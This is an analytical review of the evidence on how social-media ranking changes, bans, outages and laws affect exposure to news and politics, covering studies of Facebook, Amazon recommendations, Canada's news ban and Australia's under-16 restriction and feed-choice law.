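Talaga and colleagues tested whether news and non-news had moved in parallel before 2021 and found no significant difference (p = 0.42). But the test could easily have missed a large divergence because the underlying estimates were imprecise. Across the breaks before 2021, R ranged from 0.72 to 1.43, and the 95% range for the highest value was 0.69 to 2.99. Rambachan and Roth's method is more useful. It implies that, ignoring sampling error, the drops of 2022 and 2023 would still show an effect unless the two groups had diverged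 for other reasons by about 2.3 times as much as at any earlier break.

Talaga and colleagues also checked several other explanations:

- Posting: the 40 outlets published about 597,000 posts in 2021 and 604,000 in 2024, so they had not given up on Facebook.
- Audience size: the number of Facebook users in the United States kept growing, and the proportion of Americans who used the site for news rose from 28% in 2021 to 32% in 2025.
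- Interest in news: surveys found a decline of only 7% to 10% in 2021, and visits to the websites of a subset of the outlets stayed fairly stable.
- Other platforms: the number of visits that other social networks sent to news sites was also fairly stable, while visits from Facebook fell.

These checks make it very unlikely that a general loss of interest caused most of the decline. They don't establish its exact size, because user counts don't measure time spent in the feed, and website visits are a different outcome from reactions to posts.

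Meta gave low interest as a reason for closing the News tab. It told The Desk that the number of people using the tab in Australia and the United States had dropped by over 80% in a year. But usage on Facebook alone can't show whether people had stopped wanting news there or had stopped coming across it.

Engagement also fell in other samples. NextDraft's *Meta Morphosis* quotes a news report that the 25 most-cited US news organisations lost 75% of their engagement on Facebook. In the same report, average engagement per post for the Biden and Trump campaigns was 60% lower in March 2024 than in March 2020. The campaign data are useful because Meta said its target was political content, and many news posts are not political.

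The evidence on which outlets lost most is mixed. In Talaga and colleagues' data, reactions fell by 86% for low-quality outlets, 79% for high-quality ones and 65% for those in between. The internal documents seem to show the reverse, as Social Media Today quotes the Journal's report that views of "high quality" publishers fell more than views of outlets users trusted less. But Facebook counted Fox News as high quality, while Talaga and colleagues put it in their lowest group, so a large fall for Fox News would fit both findings.

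### The rise after the policy ended

Average reactions per news post rose from 633 to 1,193 after Facebook ended the demotion, as would be expected if the demotion had reduced them. Talaga and colleagues take this rise as evidence that neither a shrinking audience nor news avoidance caused the earlier fall.

Their own comparison only weakly supports this. Relative to the non-news pages, R is 1.74, but its range is 0.83 to 3.66, so the data are also consistent with no effect. Donald Trump's inauguration came 13 days after Meta's announcement, and the data end on 13 February 2025, leaving just over five weeks of data after the announcement to separate the effects of the two events.

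Some outlets had also begun to recover before the announcement. Sherwood News reported that Facebook interactions on posts linking to Fox News rose by 30% from January to February 2025, which fits the end of the demotion. But it also found higher traffic for several other conservative outlets since Election Day, two months before Meta changed its policy. Interest in Trump's return to office could explain that earlier rise. Data from the rest of 2025 would help separate the two explanations, because the effect of a lasting ranking change should persist after excitement about the inauguration fades.

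### What the pages published

Zaman and colleagues asked 1,115 Americans to donate the list of public pages and groups they followed on Facebook. They took a random 10% of the roughly 251,000 pages and groups and downloaded their posts from between 2012 and July 2023 using CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for tracking public posts. A language model labelled about 187 million posts as political or not. After weighting the donors to resemble the US population, they estimated that 18% of the posts people could have seen from the pages and groups they followed were political.

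They call this "potential exposure". A post counts equally whether the feed showed it to every follower or to none. The study also seems to use a single list for the whole period, so a post from 2013 would count towards the potential exposure of someone who began following the page years later.

For each ranking change, Zaman and colleagues used a structural time-series model to forecast what would have happened without it. After the January 2018 change, the political share of posts was 15.5% above the forecast in the first year and 22.1% above it by the fourth. These are relative increases, so if the forecast share was 18%, the actual share in the first year would be about 21%. The number of political posts differed from the forecast by less than 1%. After the reduction began in 2021, the number of political posts was 0.4% to 0.6% below the forecast, and the political share did not change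 significantly.

Zaman and colleagues conclude that the 2018 change made people's feeds more political by filtering out non-political posts. Their data can't show this, because demoting a post does not remove it from CrowdTangle. If Facebook had hidden every non-political post from its users, the political share of posts in this dataset would have stayed the same.

If the number of political posts stayed level and their share rose, the pages must have published fewer non-political posts. If 18 of every 100 posts were political at first, a 15.5% relative increase in that share means that non-political posts fell from 82 to about 69, or by 16%. The ranking change could have caused this if shops, hobby groups and entertainers posted less once fewer people saw their posts. That would be an effect on publishers, and users could still have seen either more or less politics.

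The forecasts also have a problem, because the 2018 change may have affected one of the comparison series, "overall activity levels". If pages responded by cutting back on non-political posts, overall activity fell too.

The 2021 results are also hard to reconcile with each other. The main analysis showed no significant change in the political share, but the breakdown by group shows declines in political exposure for almost every group, including 13% for people aged 65 and over and 9% for White users in 2022. Unless the two analyses cover different periods or outcomes, the overall share should have fallen noticeably too.

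### Why the two findings are compatible

Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 posts a week both before and after a demotion, but Facebook shows each post to 10,000 people before the demotion and 2,500 after. Supply has not changed, exposure has fallen by 75%, and reactions have probably fallen by a similar amount. Zaman and colleagues would find almost no effect on this newspaper, while Talaga and colleagues would find a very large one.

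The studies agree on the outcome they both measured, the number of posts. The 40 news outlets published slightly more posts in 2024 than in 2021, and the number of political posts on the donors' pages hardly changed. Zaman and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that publishers kept posting about politics, but it does not support their suggestion that the 2021 policy had a negligible effect on how much politics users felt they saw.

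Meta's own figures are consistent with political posts making up a smaller share of what people saw on Facebook than of what pages published. According to company reports cited by Zaman and colleagues, sources that users followed provided 30% to 40% of what they saw in their feeds in 2021 and 2022. If 18% of those posts had been political, political posts from followed sources alone would have made up 5% to 7% of the feed. Meta reported that political content from all sources made up less than 3%. A narrower definition of politics could also explain the gap.

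The studies also differ in subject, because news and politics only partly overlap. On the news pages in Zaman and colleagues' sample, 59% of posts were political. If political posts had drawn as many reactions each as other posts, hiding all of them would have reduced a news page's average by 59%. Talaga and colleagues found a larger fall, so either political posts had drawn more reactions each than other posts or non-political news also lost reactions.

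### Views of links after 2018

Views measure exposure more closely than posts or reactions do. Fraxanet and colleagues used monthly view counts from a dataset Facebook released to researchers, which covers links that users shared publicly at least 100 times. They studied US users from January 2017 to December 2020, so their results do not cover the later reduction in politics. They compared 1,231 popular news sites with the other sites in the dataset.

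Views of news links fell during 2017, rose from early 2018 until early 2020, and then dropped abruptly. Likes, comments and shares followed much the same pattern, as did views of links to other sites, although those views rose less steadily. Views of these other links rose in 2018, but one would expect them to have fallen if Facebook had filtered non-political posts out of the feed that year, as Zaman and colleagues suggest. However, links are only one kind of post, and the counts include links that friends shared.

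This pattern also affects how to read Talaga and colleagues' result for 2018, which showed no significant difference between news and non-news pages (R = 0.72, with a range of 0.35 to 1.50). Their design can detect a demotion aimed at news, but it cannot detect a ranking change that raises or lowers both groups by the same percentage, however large, because R would be 1.

Fraxanet and colleagues do not claim that Facebook's ranking caused either turning point. The 2020 drop coincided with the start of the pandemic, and they had no firm date for that year's ranking change, so they chose March as the most likely month. The dataset includes only links with at least 100 shares, which may also have exaggerated both turns. The 2018 change rewarded reshares, so more links would have reached 100 shares even if people saw no more links overall. Reducing the weight of reshares in 2020 would have had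 the opposite effect.

The dataset has had errors too. In September 2021, researchers learned that it had left out US users whose political leaning Facebook had not classified. These users accounted for more than half of engagement. Facebook reportedly corrected the omission later.

After both turning points, the gap widened between the news sites that liberals and conservatives clicked on, and low-quality sites gained a larger share of clicks, even though engagement rose after 2018 and fell after 2020. Fraxanet and colleagues suggest that comments could explain this. People with strong political views comment more than moderates do, so a feed that gives more weight to comments may favour the more extreme sites those people read. The 2018 change gave more weight to both comments and reshares. The 2020 change seems to have reduced only the weight of reshares, which would have made comments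 relatively more important even as total engagement fell.

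## Laws, bans, outages and surges in demand

Platforms often change their ranking to fix an existing problem, as YouTube did with clickbait, so a trend that began before the change may explain part of what happens afterward. Laws and outages caused by engineering mistakes are usually less related to recent clicks on one platform, so they can provide better evidence than ranking updates.

Such events are still not random. Parliaments tend to regulate a platform when the public is already worried about it, and worried people may be changing their habits anyway. Laws are public months or years before they take effect, which gives users and companies time to adjust. Some companies also comply more fully than others. Bans remove much more than the recommender.

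### A surge of visits to one product

Amazon's product pages list other products under the heading "Customers who bought this also bought". In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) estimated how many clicks on this list took shoppers to pages they would not otherwise have visited.

Counting every click on a recommendation overstates how many page visits recommendations cause. Someone shopping for winter gloves may click on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. Sharma and colleagues call this a convenience click, because the link only saved the shopper some effort. They call a click causal if the shopper would not have reached the page without the link. Convenience clicks should be common, because Amazon recommends products that the same people tend to want.

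A burst of publicity seems to offer a way to separate the two, since it sends people to a product page for reasons unconnected with the recommender. But when George Saunders promoted a new book on *The Colbert Report* in 2013, viewers may also have become interested in Saunders's earlier books, which Amazon recommended beside it. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked for surges in which visits to one product jumped while direct visits to the recommended products, through search or browsing, stayed steady. If no more people than usual want the recommended products, the number of convenience clicks should not change. Any extra clicks are then causal, and the number of causal clicks per visit is:

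ρ = Δr / Δv

Δv is the increase in visits to the product during the surge, and Δr is the increase in clicks from its page to the recommended products. The causal share of ordinary clicks is then:

λ = ρv₀ / r₀

Here v₀ and r₀ are the visits and clicks before the surge. Suppose a pair of headphones normally gets 100 visits a day, which lead to 12 clicks on recommended products. After a celebrity mentions the headphones, visits rise to 1,100 and clicks rise to 42, while direct visits to the recommended products stay level. The surge added 30 clicks and 1,000 visits, so ρ is 30 / 1,000, or 3%. At that rate, the usual 100 visits produce 3 causal clicks, so λ is 3 / 12, or 25%. The other 9 clicks would have happened anyway.

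This is an instrumental-variable estimate. An instrument is something that changes how many people receive a treatment and affects the outcome only by doing so. Here the surge is the instrument, seeing the product page is the treatment, and clicking on a recommendation is the outcome. Dividing the change in the outcome by the change in the treatment gives the average effect for people who saw the page because of the surge, which may differ from the effect for everyone else.

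Sharma and colleagues used browsing records from 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their data. Between September 2013 and May 2014, these people made 23.4 million visits to 1.38 million Amazon products. Codes in the web addresses showed whether they had arrived through a search, a recommendation or some other link. The researchers counted a surge when a product drew at least ten different users in a day and at least five times as many visits as each of three baselines: its median day, the previous day and the average of the previous week. They found 4,774 surges on 4,126 products, and about 90% of them passed the test for steady demand.

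In the surges that passed, ρ was about 3% and λ was about 25%, so at least three-quarters of the clicks on the list would probably have happened without it.

The test for steady demand was fairly loose, allowing direct visits to a recommended product to vary by up to 30% of the size of the surge. In the headphones example that is 300 visits, ten times the 30 extra clicks the estimate depends on. However, when Sharma and colleagues inspected the surges that passed, direct visits typically varied by only a handful. Any remaining shared demand would make ρ too high, so it would not undermine the conclusion that most clicks were convenience clicks. Even with the loosest version of the test, ρ was only about 4%.

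A more serious concern is that λ takes a rate measured on surge visitors and applies it to ordinary visitors. Someone who follows a link to a cheap e-book may buy it and leave without looking at anything else. If surge visitors browse less than ordinary ones, ρ is too low and the recommender causes more than a quarter of the clicks. Sharma and colleagues found that deal websites supplied only about 3% of visits to surging e-books. Excluding these visits changed little, and excluding the Christmas season made no significant difference. But surge visitors were more interested in the product's category than typical visitors, and e-books were over-represented.

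The result also agrees with a randomised experiment that Sharma and colleagues cite, in which recommendations on a Latin American shopping site raised page views per user by 5% to 9%. About 30% of visits to Amazon product pages came through recommendations of all kinds, and a quarter of that is roughly 8% of visits. The agreement may be partly luck, since the shops were different and the 8% figure is right only if every kind of recommendation works like the "also bought" list.

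Such a surge isolates the effect of a recommendation because the list stays in place and only the number of people who see it changes. A lockdown would not isolate it, because it raises demand for many products at once. The 25% figure is a poor guide to a video feed, because many shoppers who want a hat will search for one, but few people would have searched for the particular video TikTok shows them next.

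### Outages

In October 2021, a faulty configuration change took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline for about six hours. The timing was close to random because it was unrelated to what users were reading or how they felt. Outages caused by heavy use are less random because they coincide with unusually busy moments. A researcher could compare visits to news sites during the October outage with visits during the same hours in other weeks. No country could serve as a comparison group because the outage was worldwide, but few other events would start and stop at the same times.

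This comparison would measure the effect of losing Facebook as a whole. People may wait until the service returns, so the researcher would need to check whether they caught up later that evening. A six-hour outage also can't show what would happen if people lost Facebook for a year and had time to form other habits.

A failure of only the recommender would be much more useful than a full outage. Suppose a service shows everyone a chronological feed for three hours while engineers repair the ranking system. People keep their friends, groups and messages, and most of them probably don't notice the change, so publicity is unlikely to affect the result. But outsiders probably won't notice either, and the company may have the only record of the failure.

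### Canada's news ban

Canada's Online News Act required large platforms to negotiate payments to news publishers. Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram from August 2023, only for users in Canada. The block covered popular and unpopular news outlets alike, so Meta was not selecting outlets by how well they were doing. But Meta had warned of the block before the law passed, so publishers had time to direct readers to their own websites and newsletters.

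A year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, reported that Canadian news outlets had lost most of their engagement on the two platforms. This mainly confirms that the block worked, since a large fall was almost inevitable. To find out whether Canadians read less news or knew less about politics, researchers would need data on visits to news sites and surveys of the same people before and after the block.

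The United States is an obvious comparison, but Facebook had also been reducing news there since 2021. Comparing the two countries would therefore estimate the effect of removing news from a feed that already contained less of it, which is a smaller change than removing news from the Facebook of 2020. Wildfires also forced large evacuations in Canada within weeks of the block. The fires would have sent many people directly to news sites, which could hide a loss of readers who used to come from Facebook.

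The news ban lets researchers study the effect of losing access to one kind of content. Facebook's recommender kept running and filled the space with other posts, so any effect on users combines the loss of news with the effect of those posts.

### Australia's age restriction

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to A$54.6 million (Nowak, 2026, *What can we learn from Australia’s social media ban for teens?*). The Stanford Social Media Lab is working with the Australian government to evaluate the law's effects.

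Researchers can compare the same children before and after the restriction on under-16s, or compare children just under 16 with those just over. Both age groups have the same school holidays and hear the same news, so the second comparison removes the effects of many concurrent events. It only works well if the restriction changes what the younger group does.

Australian children's use of restricted platforms has not changed very much so far. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports on surveys of 10- to 15-year-olds by the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. In November and December 2025, 52.4% had an account on at least one restricted platform. By March and April 2026, this had fallen to 42.1% of 803 children, but 81.5% had used one of the platforms in the previous four weeks, with or without an account. The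 surveys may slightly underestimate the fall in accounts, because some children may have closed theirs before the first survey, knowing the restriction was coming.

Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 from before the country's social media ban for under-16s until three months after it. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16.

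If use among 14- and 15-year-olds would otherwise have changed as it did among over-16s, the restriction reduced it by more than the before-and-after figures suggest. But older teenagers may have had their own reasons for using social media more, such as finishing school or starting a job. The sample is also small for this comparison. If it were split evenly into three age groups, each would have about 136 people.

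Comparisons by age would be even harder with the platforms' own records. In the Newcastle study, between 9% and 29% of adolescents reported using someone else's account, depending on the platform, and 15% to 19% reported using a fake one. The platform would attribute a 15-year-old's viewing to a 17-year-old brother if it happened on his account, and would count a 15-year-old who opened a new account and claimed to be 16 as part of the older comparison group. Both errors would make the restriction appear to have reduced use by under-16s and increased use by older teenagers, even if nobody had changed how much they watched.

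Lying about age does not seem difficult. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check*, reports that testers opened 50 accounts with a declared age of 16 and that nine of ten platforms never asked for proof.

Weak compliance also makes effects on well-being harder to detect. The share of children with accounts fell by 10.3 percentage points, so the average effect on all children will be much smaller than the effect on those who gave up their accounts. Researchers can estimate the effect on those who gave up accounts by using the restriction as an instrument, as with the surges on Amazon. Suppose the restriction raised average well-being by 0.01 standard deviations, and did so only by getting children off their accounts. The effect on the children who gave them up would then be 0.01 / 0.103, or about 0.10 standard deviations. The same division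 turns a margin of error of ±0.05 on the average effect into one of about ±0.5, so an evaluation could easily miss a substantial benefit or harm.

The assumption behind this division is also doubtful. If half the class leaves, a child who keeps an account may be lonelier online or may spend more time with friends in person. The restriction would then affect children who kept their accounts, and the calculation would wrongly attribute those effects to the children who gave theirs up.

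Children might also have moved to services outside the restriction. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that nearly 22% of children were on Pinterest and that there was no statistically significant change in their use of AI chatbots. The Pinterest figure alone can't show whether children moved there because of the restriction.

Early results are therefore much better evidence about enforcement than about the effects of social media. If children's well-being does not change, the reason may be that most of them never left the platforms. The Newcastle researchers expect the full effects could take years to appear.

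Stricter enforcement could give researchers a second event to study. On 1 July 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to strengthen enforcement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment* (2026). If account ownership falls sharply after a later crackdown and well-being changes at the same time, that would be more convincing evidence than either change alone. Courts could also change the restriction, since legal challenges were due to be heard in November.

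Even with full compliance, the restriction would test the effect of having an account, not of the recommender alone. A child without an account loses messages, followers and the ability to post, as well as recommendations based on past use, but can still watch recommended videos on services that don't require a login.

### Laws aimed at the recommender

A law that changes recommendations but leaves people free to use the service comes closer to testing the effect of ranking than a ban does. *Platform Recommendation Algorithms, Niche Market Entry, and Quality Competition* (Cai, Han and Gu, 2025) treats UK regulation of Amazon's recommendation algorithm as a natural experiment and uses difference-in-differences to study the variety, quality, price and purchase of products in niche markets.

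These outcomes depend on sellers as well as shoppers. If a small seller becomes more likely to appear in recommendations, it may enter a market it had avoided or cut its prices to compete. Shoppers may then buy more because the products are better or cheaper, rather than because Amazon shows them in a different order. The study can estimate the regulation's effect on the whole market, which is probably what a regulator wants to know, but not the effect of ranking on shoppers when products and prices stay the same. Sellers that operate in several countries could also introduce their new products and prices in the comparison group.

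Other laws leave the choice of feed to users. Since August 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer a recommendation option that does not use profiling. Chinese rules that took effect in March 2022 require companies to let users turn personalised recommendations off. Neither law creates a group of otherwise similar people with a different feed, because people who change the setting probably trust algorithms less than other users and may already have been trying to spend less time online.

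A researcher can avoid this selection by comparing everyone who was offered the choice with people elsewhere who were not. But if 2% of users switch and each cuts their use by 20%, average use falls by 0.4%. Ordinary week-to-week changes in a country's use of a platform could easily hide an effect of that size. The Digital Services Act also introduced many other obligations, so a change in average use might not be caused by the new setting.

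Australia has passed a law that could reach many more people. *My feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), a media release of 8 September, said platforms would have to notify new and existing users and ask them to choose a default feed, either keeping personalised recommendations or seeing posts from the friends and creators they follow. Parliament passed the bill on 25 November (Taylor, 2026, *Digital duty of care laws*).

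The law had not changed anyone's feed by early December 2026. According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), the government has announced a 12-month transition for the wider law, and the communications minister can now decide which services must offer the choice and how the controls should work.

*Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the plan as a switch to chronological feeds and a possible trial for other countries. But GeekRadar points out that the choice determines which accounts supply the posts, not the order in which they appear. A platform could still rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement. The change would then test the effect of removing posts from strangers and provide little evidence about ranking. If one platform used chronological order and another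 did not, researchers would be studying two different treatments under the same law.

Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, has warned that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction also drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). Mosseri has a commercial reason to oppose the law, and 50% is the largest fall, not the usual one. Constantin also notes that supporters of the law see less time on the platform as a benefit. If 10% of Australian users switched to a chronological feed and each cut their engagement by half, total engagement in Australia would fall by about 5%, assuming that they had been as active as everyone else.

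The notifications could allow a better study if platforms sent them to different users at different times, in an order unrelated to how people use the service. Suppose 20% of notified users use the followed-accounts feed, compared with 5% of those still waiting, and the notified group spends an average of 3 minutes a day less on the app. The notification can then be used as an instrument, and dividing 3 minutes by the 15-point difference in take-up gives an estimated reduction of 20 minutes a day for people who switched because of the notification. This estimate would be too high if the notification also made people who kept their old feed think about how much time they were spending on the app and use it less.

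If every user gets the notification on the same day, researchers will have to compare Australians with people in another country, such as New Zealand. That comparison would also include the effects of the rest of the law, which requires services to protect under-18s from addictive design features and, Taylor reports, gives people a way to sue platforms for harm. To avoid lawsuits, a platform might remove endless scrolling for everyone in Australia at about the same time as it introduces the choice of feed. To separate the effects of these changes, researchers will need to start recording what Australians see, and how their apps work, before the transition ends.

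## How creators and the recommender respond to a change

If many Australians switch to a feed of followed accounts, creators who depended on reaching strangers will probably post differently, and the platforms' recommenders will learn from different clicks. Both responses could alter what people see, including people who kept their old feed. Most ranking changes can have such side effects, which complicate any comparison between users, posts or pages that the change affected and those it did not.

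### Competition for places in a feed

A feed might have ten places, five filled by news and five by sport. If the platform demotes news so that only two news posts remain, sport fills the three empty places and now has eight. News loses 60% of its exposure, and sport gains 60% even though the platform did not target it.

A researcher who uses sport as the comparison group will exaggerate the effect. News lost 3 places and sport gained 3, so difference-in-differences gives −3 − 3 = −6, twice the real loss. Proportionally, news has 0.4 times its earlier exposure and sport has 1.6 times. Dividing 0.4 by 1.6 gives 0.25, so the demotion appears to have cut exposure to news by 75% instead of 60%.

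The exaggeration is smaller when the demoted posts were a small part of the feed. If news had filled one place in ten and lost 60% of those places, everything else would have gained only 6.7%, and the proportional estimate would be a fall of 62.5%. Interference therefore probably explains little of the rise in reactions to non-news pages after Facebook demoted news. Comparing changes in the number of places would still give twice the true loss, so proportions are safer here.

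Random assignment doesn't solve the problem of creators competing for the same places. In *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024) studied a new algorithm for promoted videos on Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video platform. When a random half of creators had the new algorithm, their videos filled 56% of the places and the other half's filled 44%, so creators with the algorithm got 27% more exposure than those without it. But the extra exposure came from the creators without it. If every creator had the new algorithm, they would share the same number of places as before.

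The researchers also divided creators and viewers into three separate markets to find the effect of a full rollout. One ran the experiment just described, one used only the new algorithm and one used only the old. The test lasted eight days in 2024 and covered about a million videos. On one measure of engagement, the simple comparison of creators showed a significant gain, while the comparison of whole markets showed a significant loss. Treated videos had reached more viewers, and those viewers differed by 7% to 9% in characteristics that predict engagement. Outsiders who study a feature open to only some accounts face the same risk, without separate markets to check their results against.

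### What newspapers change

Creators have a reason to respond to ranking because it determines how much attention their work gets. Their response can improve content. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which an algorithm can send viewers to a creator partly as an incentive to produce better work. Garz and Szucs found that German newspapers posted more substantive political news after Facebook began to favour quality.

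Creators can respond only to what they believe about the ranking, and those beliefs may be wrong. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that some creators think algorithms favour provocative posts and adjust their own posts accordingly. Announcing an algorithm change can therefore affect what people post even if the platform has barely changed its software.

In *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) tested how newspapers responded to Facebook's announcement on 19 July 2022 that it was reducing political content worldwide. Shen matched the print headlines of articles in 11 US newspapers with the Facebook posts for the same articles. Print headlines are a good comparison because they cover the same stories but Facebook does not rank them. Shen scored the slant of each headline and post by whether Democrats or Republicans in Congress used its phrases more, with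 negative scores indicating a left slant.

With s for the slant of the post and p for the slant of the print headline, the regression is:

|s − p| = outlet + date + b₀|p| + b₁(After × |p|) + error

The outcome is the gap between the two versions. Shen uses |p| to measure how political a story is, and so how strongly the announcement should affect it. In the three weeks before the announcement, the gap was 0.71 points larger for each extra point of print slant (b₀). In the three weeks after, it was 0.41 points larger, a reduction of 43% (b₁ = −0.30, standard error 0.09). The reduction was 41% with two-week windows and 31% with four-week windows.

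Several checks support a response to the announcement. Emotional tone and the number of posts per day did not change, and Shen found no significant effect on placebo dates. Average views per post fell by 27%, while comments and shares per view stayed about the same, as expected if Facebook had shown the posts to fewer people. However, the Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion four days before the three-week window opened, so changes in the news may also have made the language of political stories quite different before and after the announcement.

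Facebook posts moved closer to the print headlines after the announcement, but they did not necessarily become more neutral. In another of Shen's regressions, each point of slant in the print headline was associated with 0.34 points of slant in the post before the announcement and 0.63 points after it. A story with a print score of 2 would therefore have had a post score about 0.7 points higher than a story with a neutral print headline before the announcement, and about 1.3 points higher after it. This fits Shen's explanation that newspapers put less effort into rewriting headlines for Facebook once doing so brought fewer views, but it is not evidence that demoting politics made headlines less partisan.

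The slant score is also crude. A New York Times post about Republicans' plan to "Repeal the Affordable Care Act" scored −7.17, while the print headline, about "Dismantling the Care Act", scored 0. The scores presumably differ because only the post used the law's usual name, though many readers would find "dismantling" more loaded than "repeal".

Shen also estimates that changing the algorithm could remove about 90% of the slant that newspapers add online. This figure comes from simulations with a model of users, Facebook and newspapers, not from the comparison around 19 July. In the model, newspapers value views but place no clear value on comments or shares, so they have little reason to add slant once the algorithm stops rewarding it. The 90% figure therefore depends on whether the model correctly describes how editors choose headlines.

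### What users pass on

Users also influence the supply of news, because their shares put articles into other people's feeds. Shaw studied Facebook's January 2018 "meaningful social interactions" change in *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*. The data cover views and shares of about 811,000 articles from 35 US news outlets between January 2017 and January 2019, with users grouped into five categories from very left-wing to very right-wing.

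Shaw first estimated homophily, the degree to which the network connects like-minded people. The data don't include who saw whose posts, so Shaw measured how well one group's shares of an article predicted another group's views of it the next month, allowing for that second group's earlier views. The strength of this link, γᵢⱼ, depends on the political distance between sharers in group i and viewers in group j:

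γᵢⱼ = θ − χ|i − j|

Here θ is the strength of the link within a group, and χ is how much it weakens with each step of political distance. A larger χ means more homophily, which rose in January 2018. Shaw describes the increase as roughly a doubling, but the estimates are on a logarithmic scale, and the three versions imply that homophily rose to between 2.4 and 3.5 times its earlier level.

Using the date of the change as an instrument, Shaw then estimated what a 1% increase in homophily does:

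- The gap in engagement between unreliable and reliable outlets grows by 0.41%.
- The average divisiveness of shared articles rises by 0.05%.
- "Tribalism" rises by 0.46%. This is the tendency of people who see an article to share it more if it matches their politics.

Each figure is in effect one before-and-after change divided by another, based on 18 monthly observations. The division is valid only if the ranking change affected sharing through homophily alone. But Facebook also gave more weight to comments and less space to publishers' own posts, and it introduced a separate update against untrusted news sources at the same time. The evidence that something changed on Facebook is stronger, because unreliable outlets gained on reliable ones there but not in visits to their websites or in Google searches for them.

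Shaw attributes the rise in tribalism to people sharing partisan articles more boldly when they expect a friendly audience. Better targeting could also explain the rise. If the new ranking got better at showing partisan articles to the people within each political group who would share them, shares per view would increase even if nobody had become bolder. The study measures which articles users shared, so it can't show whether publishers began writing different ones.

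### Ranking as selection

*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues more broadly that ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply of posts available to everyone gradually changes. A feed could therefore do serious harm even if experiments find that it barely changes its users' opinions, because users in both arms of an experiment are reading from the same altered supply.

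This commentary presents no new data. The newspaper studies support one part of it, since they suggest that professional editors adjust to ranking changes, sometimes within weeks. They don't show that ranking increases the supply of misinformation, and Garz and Szucs found a response in the opposite direction.

The mix of posts could also change without any creator learning to post differently. For example, a platform might have 500 calm accounts and 500 angry ones. If a new ranking gave calm posts so few readers that 200 calm accounts quit, angry accounts would rise from 50% to 62.5% of those remaining, even though no account had changed its tone. To separate this effect from learning, researchers would need to follow the same accounts through a ranking change and also count which accounts leave and which join. A study that tracked only the surviving accounts would miss the change in this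 example.

### What the recommender learns

A recommender retrains on what users do, so a temporary change can keep affecting feeds after the platform removes it. The sleep-reminder experiment by Luo and colleagues provides unusually detailed evidence of this. It ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. The researchers analysed 100,000 users who were assigned to the campaign and 100,000 who were not.

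The campaign consisted of short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores for each user until one of them appeared in that user's feed. The bonus could therefore add only one video per person, while a typical feed has about 400 videos a day. In the campaign group, 18.5% of users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

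During the campaign week, the campaign group used the app 2.18% more than the control group overall and 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. The campaign showed no effect on people who never opened the app at those hours, or on viewing of live streams, which the bonus did not cover. Total use remained 0.8% to 1% higher for the next six weeks before the difference faded, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

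Luo and colleagues call their proposed mechanism "forced exploration". If a recommender underestimates how much someone likes celebrity videos, it shows them few and so collects little data that could correct the estimate. The bonus put a celebrity video in front of such people, and their reactions supplied the missing data. The recommender then showed them more related material after the bonus ended.

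Feeds did change in roughly this way. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign gained the most. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games in users' recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the control group, while the share of current affairs was 1.3% lower. Because the platform assigned users at random, a concurrent event can't explain these differences.

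The evidence for a hidden taste for celebrities is weaker. The share of celebrity entertainment was only 0.6% higher in those eight weeks, much less than the increase for games. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest effects among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are largest for that group, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Alternatively, the reminders may have kept some people on the app later than usual, and the recommender may have adapted to what they watched then. In that case, the recommender would still have learned from behaviour the campaign caused, but the campaign need not have revealed any preference for celebrities.

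The recommender learns from all users together, so the control group's feeds may have shifted slightly in the same direction. That would make the measured effects too small, though probably not by much with only 10% of users in the campaign. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Cong and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem when a platform tests two algorithms at once and each trains on data the other has generated, and reports that it affected the results of a large test on a global recommender. Comparisons between countries have the same weakness if a platform changes its feed in one country but trains a single model on data from every country.

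### One user's feed and everyone's feed

An experiment on a few users and a change for everyone can give different results without either being wrong. Let Y(a, b) be the average outcome for a user who has feed a while everyone else has feed b, with 0 for the old feed and 1 for the new one. The two effects are:

- Effect of changing one user's feed: Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)
- Effect of changing everyone's feed: Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

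*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls the effect of changing everyone's feed the global treatment effect.

Suppose 20 of every 100 posts that people see are political. A new feed reduces this to 16 if only one user has it. If everyone has it, publishers write less about politics because fewer people see it, and the number falls to 10. A small experiment would find a drop of 4 posts, and a perfect study of the full rollout would find a drop of 10. The smaller effect is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to change their own settings, but a regulator deciding whether to require the new feed for everyone needs to know the larger one.

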